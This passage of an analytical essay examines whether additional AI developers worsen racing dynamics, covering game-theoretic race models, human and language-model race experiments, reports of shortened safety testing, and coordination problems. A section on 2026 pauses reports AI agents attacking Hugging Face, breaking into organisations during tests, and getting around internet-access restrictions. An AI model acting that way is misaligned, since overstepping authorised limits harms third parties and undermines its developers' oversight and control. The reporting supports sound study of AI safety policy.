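Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is es and the gain from cutting corners is ε × es/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its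 own choice alone, the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en. When μ is above en, every team chooses complete safety. With e = μ = 1, the probability is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

An extra rival makes a team less likely to win. Since only the winner's safety matters, the team then has less reason to worry about its own carelessness, while its gain from cutting corners stays the same.

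If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can therefore be careful, while weak teams still take risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the second-strongest, which Armstrong and colleagues write as Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Winning this way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gives up as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

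The table applies their formulas with e = 0.5.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| their own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in most of these cases. The exception is private information at μ = 4, where going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. With five teams, the winner is more often weak enough to take risks (24 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent with two). But the best of five weak teams is usually not very weak, so it gives up only a sixth of its safety on average, compared with a third for the better of two. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already about 5 per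 cent or less, so the exception offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks the present race is dangerous.

Developers and outside testers publish benchmark scores, so the public case is probably the most realistic for released AI models. In this case, more teams raise the risk because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ for two teams and a sixth for five. A new team that ranks third or lower doesn't change the gap, so it doesn't affect the risk. The model assumes that a newcomer is as likely as any other team to be the best, which overstates the chances of most companies founded since ChatGPT.

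Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. This works in the model because a merger removes a competitor without changing the others. In practice, a merger can also turn a weak competitor into a strong one, as may have happened when most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft.

### How another laboratory changes the pace

Gan studies speed rather than precautions. His model covers a "takeoff" period, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all of them. Otherwise, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π.

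A laboratory has two reasons to arrive a month earlier. It gets its money sooner, which is worth the monthly interest rate r, and it improves its odds of winning the prize. The size of this second gain depends on κ, which measures how much a month's lead matters. With N equally fast laboratories, the total gain from saving a month, as a fraction of what the laboratory expects to earn, is

r + κ(N − 1)Π / (N(Π + NB))

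Arriving earlier also makes a catastrophe more likely. Gan assumes that each laboratory's own system carries one Nth of the industry's hazard, so it counts only that part when it decides how fast to go. Multiplying the gain by N gives the hurdle, meaning how much a month of delay would have to reduce the industry's hazard before a laboratory accepted it:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 7.5 per cent a month, and the prize at three times B. With three laboratories, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6, or about 8.3 per cent a month.

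| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

If the laboratories followed a common rule that maximised their joint profit, the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. Without that rule, the third laboratory adds 22 percentage points to the risk and the fourth adds only 6. A fifth adds nothing, because the other four already spend as much on capability as the model allows.

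The value of a lead affects the risk of catastrophe about as much as the number of laboratories does. If a month's lead were worth half as much, three laboratories would face a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly less than two laboratories face at the original value. If the prize did not depend on speed at all, the chance for three would be 12 per cent.

These percentages are illustrative, not estimates. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability and chose κ to produce this result. The row for three laboratories is therefore an input, and only the differences between the rows come from the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ gives the assumed result. Gan cites surveys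 of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, but the questions were not about a full-speed takeoff, for which the risk should be higher.

A more serious problem for the claim about entrants is the assumption that each laboratory carries one Nth of the hazard. This means that a fourth laboratory's entry makes the other three laboratories' systems less dangerous, even though their chips and methods haven't changed. Gan also tries keeping the hazard of each laboratory's system the same however many laboratories there are. His formula then gives a hurdle of 7.5 per cent for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. The hurdle falls after three because each laboratory's expected share of the prize shrinks compared with the business it keeps anyway, so it gains relatively less by speeding up.

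Under this alternative, the fourth and fifth laboratories slightly weaken the incentive to race. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places. This version seems more realistic for a new company that brings its own chips and models. It suggests that an entrant beyond the third would be dangerous mainly as another source of accidents, and much less because of its effect on the others' pace.

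### When more rivals mean less recklessness

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn concluded that a race is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer with each additional one. His later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda reached the opposite conclusion.

Each of N players chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning, but restrictions looser than some unknown threshold cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Being stricter than the others therefore lowers a player's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players end up with equally loose restrictions.

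Suppose that one of them considers going slightly further. The gain is a better chance of winning, and it shrinks as N grows, because a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals than one. The cost is a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe, and this hardly changes. In Polborn's words, "dead is dead", however many others die too. If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, its equilibrium value is

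1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)]

where π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 per cent for two players, 6.1 for three and 4.5 for five. With α = 30 it is 42, 39 and 32 per cent. Even in this model, then, five players in a decisive contest are far more dangerous than two in an indecisive one.

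One reason to be cautious about applying this result to AI companies is that the formula describes only the best equilibrium. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because nobody gains by being careful alone. Polborn assumes that players will settle on the best one, which is probably easier for two firms than for ten.

The result also assumes that π stays the same for the player that most wants to win, and that player alone determines how much risk everyone takes. A new company may want to win more than any existing one. If a third player with π = 0.2 joins two with π = 0.1, the risk at α = 3 rises from 6.7 to 11 per cent. With more companies, it is more likely that one is unusually reckless, and this could easily outweigh the safety gain from larger numbers.

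Older work on patent races contains a similar disagreement, though its models don't include a catastrophe. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), firms compete to make a discovery, and a firm that spends more on research is likely to succeed sooner. Each firm commits its whole budget at the start. An additional rival makes each firm less likely to recover that money, so each spends less. The discovery still comes sooner on average, because more firms are looking for it.

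In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption and got the opposite result for the individual firm. In their model, a firm pays for research month by month until somebody wins. With another rival, the race is likely to end sooner, so a firm that spends heavily expects to do so for fewer months. This lowers the expected cost of fast research, and each firm spends more per month.

AI developers have both upfront and ongoing costs. A data centre is mostly an upfront cost, as in Loury's model, although the owner can rent it out if the race ends early. Salaries and rented chips are closer to the ongoing costs in Lee and Wilde's model. A new rival may therefore lead a start-up that rents its computing power to speed up, but discourage another company from building its first data centre.

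### What the models hold fixed

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what stays the same when a firm joins.

| Model | What stays the same | What an extra rival changes | Each firm's haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, no information | the gain from cutting corners | a team is less likely to be the winner whose safety matters | rises |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | the industry's total resources | each firm has less and puts a larger share into speed | rises |
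| Gan, main version | the industry's hazard at a given pace | each laboratory counts a smaller part of the hazard | rises |
| Gan, alternative | the hazard of each laboratory's system | the prize matters less compared with the rest of the business | highest with three |
| Polborn | the loss from a catastrophe and the strongest wish to win | a small advantage is less likely to win | falls |
| Loury | research costs, paid at the start | a firm is less likely to recover them | falls |
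| Lee and Wilde | research costs, paid until someone wins | a firm expects to pay for a shorter time | rises |

Firms hurry more in a larger field if each feels less responsible for the outcome. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can ignore its own carelessness whenever another team wins. That assumption fits a race in which the first powerful AI determines the outcome, but it fits less well if several companies run dangerous systems at once and an accident at any of them could be catastrophic. Polborn's assumption then fits better, because a firm's haste endangers it just as much in a large field as in a small one.

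The case against having a second competitor still holds. In Polborn's model, a single developer would choose a safer level than two would, and in Gan's model, a single laboratory would behave as if it followed the common rule. But the frontier has had more than one developer since before ChatGPT, so the entrants of the past four years could only have added a third or later competitor, which is where the models disagree most.

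### How close an entrant has to be

The fourth premise fails for most of the new companies if one applies the public-information model of Armstrong and colleagues to the October standings. Google led Anthropic by one point. Removing every company founded since ChatGPT would have changed neither this gap nor the leader's incentive to take risks.

A follower matters more in Gan's model, where a late arrival can still win the prize. With his value for κ, a laboratory that arrives a year after a rival is 40 per cent as likely to win as the rival. The longest plausible lag for the best open-weight models is about eight months, and a laboratory that arrives that long after two equally fast leaders would still win 22 per cent of the time, so the leaders could not ignore it.

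The first and fourth premises therefore partly conflict. If κ were ten times as large, whoever arrived first would nearly always win the prize, and the same follower would win only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The leaders would then race each other harder but would have little reason to care about companies eight months behind. If customers are willing to buy from followers, more entrants matter, but being first is worth less. An entrant strengthens the incentive to race most clearly when it is almost level with the leaders, and in October none was. Moonshot was 13 points behind and xAI was 24.

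Rivals can learn little from published scores about what a company has not released. Safe Superintelligence has several billion dollars and no public model, so its rivals can only guess how strong it is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, hiding capabilities can raise or lower the risk. With five teams and e = 0.5, the risk at μ = 4 is 4.0 per cent when each team knows only its own strength and 27 per cent when all teams' strengths are public. At μ = 1, where cutting corners can decide the race, secrecy raises the risk slightly, from 67 to 72 per cent.

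## Evidence that rivals change how developers behave

Formal models describe what a calculating company would do in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how paid participants behaved in one.

### An experiment with two players

Of the 471 people recruited online for the experiment, 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100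 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The table gives the expected earnings from a nine-round race for a player who makes the same choice every time.

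| Player's choice | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 6.8 |

A player facing an unsafe rival earns more by playing unsafely, even at the highest risk, because a player who stays safe is certain to lose. If the rival always plays safely, playing unsafely in every round earns more only at the lowest risk. But a single unsafe round is enough to beat that rival, and it raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99 when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

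The players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's attitudes to gambling would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved.

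The other findings come from unplanned analyses. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move, which makes sense given the earnings in the table.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.11). By contrast, players who had just chosen unsafely were slightly more likely to do so again if they were in front. This may be partly because people who often choose unsafely get in front by doing so.

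Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show whether people are more careful without a rival or less careful with several. In addition, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas people usually worry that an AI race will lead to a disaster that harms everyone. The results do suggest that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another.

### The same race with language models

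In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) followed up with language models instead of people. They first tested seven models in the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. They then ran races of three to five companies with two small OpenAI models, using the same model for every company in a race.

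| Share of unsafe choices | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less careful as the field grew, although the temptation to take risks increased. Breaking a two-way tie gains a player 50 points of prize money, and breaking a five-way tie gains 80. But earnings per round also depend on the size of the field. If everybody plays safe, each player earns 0.33 points a round in a field of three and loses 0.2 in a field of five, so Pham and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of group size. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and no matching two-player races.

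These models are poor stand-ins for companies. Describing a company's executive in the prompt as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any change in the number of players did. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. That test did not cover the two models in the larger races, which may do better.

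### Google after ChatGPT

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a rival changing a real developer's behaviour. The rival, OpenAI, was already in the field, and Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes it as a seven-year-old start-up. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not fully released it. The number of developers had not changed, but Google had learned that the public wanted the product.

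Google moved faster after ChatGPT's release. Its senior executives met to review their AI plans less than two weeks after the release, and chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a "code red". Google planned more than 20 new products for 2023, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. The Information reported that on Bard, the chatbot Google launched that March, work that might once have taken a quarter took a week, and a legal review could be completed within a day.

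Google also appears to have lowered its standards. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, draws on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. It says that at a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that products might launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85 per cent instead of 99, though child safety still required 100. In March 2023 she overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. The slides that Deccan Herald describes set a lower standard for some products, for which Google would try to reduce dangerous or hateful output rather than prevent it.

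However, Google's earlier caution was only partly about safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports that employees also attributed it to fear of bad publicity, and that a chatbot giving single answers would leave less room for advertisements. Google's ethics team had struggled since the company forced out its two leaders in 2020 and 2021. Some employees told Bloomberg that Bard had sufficient safety checks and was safer than its competitors.

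In its antitrust case against Google, the US Justice Department gave a slightly different explanation, arguing that the code red followed Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans to put ChatGPT into Bing, Fortune (2023) reported. But Google declared the code red in December, before Microsoft announced the new investment or the new Bing. The Justice Department also had a reason to stress Microsoft's role, since it was arguing that Google improves its products only when it faces competition. Both explanations involve large or established rivals.

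### DeepSeek and OpenAI's testing times

DeepSeek is a better test of what an entrant can do. A week after R1 came out in January 2025, Sam Altman called it impressive and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but R1 can't have brought that release forward by much. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman had announced that outside safety testers had finished with o3-mini and that it would ship in about two weeks.

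R1 had clearer effects on what American developers offered. OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning, as DeepSeek already did with R1, and Meta reportedly assigned teams of engineers to study DeepSeek's methods. Altman also said that OpenAI needed a different strategy on open-weight models. The company released two in August 2025, after a delay that he attributed to additional safety tests. DeepSeek's success led OpenAI to develop these models but did not stop it from postponing their release.

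The most direct evidence of reduced safety work came in April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 had six months of tests and quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Financial Times report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside.

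It is unclear which rivals were responsible. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasises open-weight competitors such as DeepSeek. Of these four companies, xAI and DeepSeek are entrants. Fewer days of testing do not necessarily mean proportionally less testing. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need fewer new tests. But the people who complained were doing the tests, so they were in a good position to judge whether they had enough time.

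That same month OpenAI revised its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that it no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, a change that may have been unrelated to competition. In a change plainly related to competition, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception applies to both entrants and incumbents, so each additional frontier developer is one more company that could trigger it.

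### Releases timed against a rival

Insiders have linked several other OpenAI releases to particular competitors. The Atlantic reported that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic helped persuade OpenAI to release ChatGPT when it did. This report counts Anthropic as an incumbent, but it was then less than two years old and a newcomer from OpenAI's point of view. Anthropic, by contrast, had a version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the competition.

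In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google, and The Washington Post reported that safety staff had to fit their tests into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, and the company reportedly moved up the release of GPT-5.2. The reports about GPT-5.2 concerned its release date and the company's product priorities, not its safety tests.

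Google, an incumbent, was the rival in both cases. Based on public evidence, competition has affected safety work at leading developers, but the best-documented examples would probably have happened even without the companies founded since ChatGPT.

### Pauses in a crowded field

In 2026 several developers slowed down while their closest rivals were only slightly behind or ahead. After a swarm of its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

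OpenAI paused more training that month after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible to slow down. They are weaker evidence against the claim that competition makes developers less careful, because most of the decisions followed an accident. A developer can have good commercial reasons to fix an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers, whatever its rivals do. The break-ins expose the developer to lawsuits and investigations, and customers don't want an agent that ignores its limits. Without rivals, the developer might also have paused for longer, or tested more thoroughly before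 the accident.

The delays also did fairly little competitive harm. If a month's lead is worth what Gan assumes, a laboratory that arrives two weeks late has a chance of winning less than 4 per cent below that of an equally fast rival. By November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the leaderboards.

### What a better test would need

A proper test would compare developers' safety work when they have different numbers of close rivals and little else differs. Since ChatGPT's release, the number of rivals has grown, but models have also become more capable, automated tests more common and governments more attentive, so simply comparing 2022 with 2026 can't separate the effects of these changes.

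The test would also need a measure of safety effort that developers do not choose. Days of testing are a poor measure if only one company automates its tests, and published results are a poor measure because companies decide which ones to release. An outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute could give every new model the same hidden tests, with the same access and time, and record how many serious faults remained at release. It would have to adjust for capability, because a more capable model can have more dangerous faults even if its developer worked harder to remove them.

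The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 took its best models off the market for nearly three weeks. Because the reason for the order was unrelated to OpenAI's or Google's safety work, the episode could help show how those two companies behave with less competition. But three weeks is probably too short to change how either company tests its models, and both knew that Anthropic could return.

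A laboratory experiment would be easier. Researchers could randomly assign people to race alone or against one, two or four rivals, keep the rewards comparable and let a single failure hurt every player. To detect a difference as large as the one between the 10 and 60 per cent risk groups, they would need about 140 independent observations for each number of rivals. They would need considerably more participants than that, because people in the same race influence one another.

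## Whether more developers make coordination harder

A developer that wants to slow down can ask its rivals to do the same, but such an agreement can fail in four ways. A member may gain by breaking it, the others may not notice a violation, the companies may never settle on terms, or a company that never joined may overtake them all. Each problem tends to get worse as the field grows.

Cheating becomes more tempting because each member's share of the benefits shrinks as others join, while a cheat can take business from more rivals.

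Cheating is harder to detect in a larger group because somebody has to inspect every member, and the group is more likely to include one that cheats. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent for three members, 30 per cent for seven and 64 per cent for twenty. These sizes match the earlier counts of three developers at the front, about seven that could affect a leader's behaviour, and perhaps twenty that train large models.

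Terms are harder to settle in a larger group because every company has to accept them. If each company has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept it is 73 per cent for three companies, 48 per cent for seven and 12 per cent for twenty. If one company's acceptance persuades others, their decisions are not independent and these figures are too low. But a larger group also has more varied interests. In July 2026 several AI companies signed a letter in support of open models. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign, and that it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the large-scale use of one model's outputs to train another.

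When developers agree to slow down, those outside the agreement benefit because they can catch up. The developers in the agreement can do little to stop new companies from forming, since their own employees are the most likely founders.

### Why cheating pays more in a larger group

Economists have studied the temptation to cheat most closely in cartels, whose members agree to produce less to raise prices. Members of an AI safety pact would also have to weigh a quick gain from cheating against the loss of future cooperation, although the pact might protect customers, whereas a cartel harms them.

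Suppose n identical firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls linearly as total output rises. Together they can earn at most 100 per period, which they share equally. If one firm cheats by producing more, the others find out after one period, and from then on every firm maximizes its own profit.

| Firms | Profit while all cooperate | Profit in the period of cheating | Profit per period afterwards | Discount factor needed |
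|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 56.3 | 44.4 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 20 | 36 | 11.1 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 10 | 30.3 | 3.3 | 0.75 |

The discount factor δ is what a firm would accept today in place of one unit of profit next period. Cooperation lasts if

δ ≥ (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n)

Cheating raises a firm's profit for one period by an eighth when there are two firms and triples it when there are ten, so a firm in the larger group has to care much more about the future to resist.

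Ordinary impatience would rarely break such a cartel. Ten firms need a discount factor of about 0.75 to cooperate. At an interest rate of 3 per cent a year, that corresponds to a delay of almost ten years, so they could cooperate if they caught cheats sooner. The chance that the contest ends matters more. If the firms need a year to respond, and there is a 30 per cent chance each year that one of them wins outright, the discount factor falls to about 0.68, which is enough for six firms to cooperate but not seven.

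Coordinating the pace of AI development is harder than running a cartel in three ways. A cartel can start afresh after a breach, but a developer that has secretly trained a better model keeps it. Cartel members can see the market price, while developers cannot see what their rivals are training. Developers who punish a cheat by racing also endanger themselves, so the cheat may doubt that they will do it. Cooperation is easier in one respect, which is that a developer that cheats also endangers itself.

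### Where few becomes many

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to provide too little of anything that benefits all their members. Suppose restraint costs one developer 10 and saves the industry 60 in lawsuits and lost trust. If the industry has three equal developers, the one that holds back gets 20 of the savings, so restraint is worthwhile, but if it has ten, that developer gets only 6, which is less than restraint costs it.

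Olson's argument works for losses that the industry divides among its members. It is weaker for a catastrophe, where each company's loss, as in Polborn's model, does not depend on how many companies there are. In 1974, the political scientist John Chamberlin raised the general objection that a larger group need not provide less of a shared good when one member's benefit does not reduce another's.

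Reinhard Selten's *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (1973) assumes that cartel contracts are enforceable, so members can't cheat and firms only have to decide whether to join. In the market described above, each of the n firms in a complete cartel earns 100/n. If one firm stays out while the others agree to restrict their output, it can expand and earn 25, and the members share 50. No firm gains by staying out when there are four or fewer, but with five, each member of a complete cartel earns 20 and would do better outside it.

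The other four would still do slightly better with an agreement (12.5 each) than without one (11.1 each), so an incomplete cartel can survive. But every firm would prefer to be the one left out. For AI developers, this means that even perfect inspections would not be enough, because inspections can't make anyone join.

*Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), by Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler, reports experiments in which collusion broke down in slightly smaller groups. Participants ran competing firms over many rounds in groups of two to five. Some pairs colluded by holding back output. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that do not cooperate. Groups of four or five never colluded and sometimes produced even more.

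These participants could not talk to each other. In a similar experiment in 2012, Miguel Fonseca and Normann let people send messages, which raised profits in groups of two, four, six and eight. AI developers can also talk, within the limits of competition law, so more than four of them could probably coordinate.

### When two developers can pace themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the risk of a shared disaster to the repeated game. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. A firm that races develops at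 full speed, and a firm that paces stays level with safety knowledge.

What happens depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing exactly as attractive as the actual risk does.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot pace permanently. Racing together raises profits faster than the risk reduces their expected value.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing by both firms breaks down. The risk is so high that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.
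- Between these limits, both racing and pacing can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Raising g, the rate at which safety advances, to 0.9 lowers the limits to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research lets the firms pace at a lower level of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an intermediate case, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the leader races, its future is worth 0.345 relative to its current profit. If it paces until the rival catches up, its future is worth 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and, by their formulas, 0.370 if the rival then paces too. Pacing is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will also pace.

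The model has only two firms. Suppose the same payoffs applied in a larger field, one racing rival was enough to make the arrangement fail, and the leader thought each rival was 80 per cent likely to pace. The leader would then go first with seven rivals but not with eight.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, presents a simpler model. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) used the term for the AI companies' position. The essay argues that the term fits only when the risk of losing control of AI is low. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, building AI alone stops being attractive once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 per cent. Above that level, the race is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation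 is best for both sides as long as each trusts the other to cooperate.

The two sides in the essay share one estimate of the risk, but real developers' estimates differ. A developer that puts the risk at 2 per cent would build even if everyone else paused, and a larger field is more likely to include such a developer.

### Hidden models

A developer is harder to trust when its best model is secret. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capabilities earn profits, create risk and become visible to its rival only after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can race unseen during the lag, and it keeps its lead after the rival responds.

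With the values above and a constant risk of 0.9, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.6 units of time. In that time, a cheating firm would build a lead that raised its profits about 36 per cent above what it would earn if the firms were level. With any longer lag, cheating is profitable and pacing breaks down. These units cannot be converted into months. If the effective hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag.

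Developers could shorten the lag by letting outsiders watch their internal work. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. Such monitoring would probably help more in a larger field, because a developer that hides a breach gets ahead of all its rivals at the same time. If every breach were visible immediately, a developer could not build a lead by cheating, so the number of rivals would matter less.

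### What one laboratory can achieve alone

A cautious developer could slow down without negotiating with the others. Gan compares this with a rule that binds everyone. In his example, three laboratories each spend half of their computing power on capability research and together face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Research share after the cut | Rivals' research share if one laboratory cuts | Chance of catastrophe if one cuts | Chance of catastrophe if all three cut |
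|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One laboratory acting alone achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what the common rule would, slightly less than its one-third share of the industry. Gan assumes that the laboratories contribute equally to the hazard, so one laboratory's restraint would presumably achieve much less in a field of ten.

The number of laboratories, N, also affects how rivals respond when one laboratory shows a little restraint. Gan finds that the rivals slow down if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times the business each laboratory keeps whoever wins, and speed up if it is less. In his example, the prize is three times that business. With two laboratories the rival slows down, with three the rivals barely react, and with four they speed up.

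Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. This is partly because, in his model, each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot later punish another for breaking the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and a pledge can hold if the risk is high enough and breaches are discovered quickly. The comparison in the table does not depend on this difference, because it covers only the case where one laboratory slows and the others do not agree to do so.

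### Sharing discoveries to keep others out

Leaders could also offer potential rivals an incentive to stay out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. Its example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have, although military alliances also explain some of that restraint.

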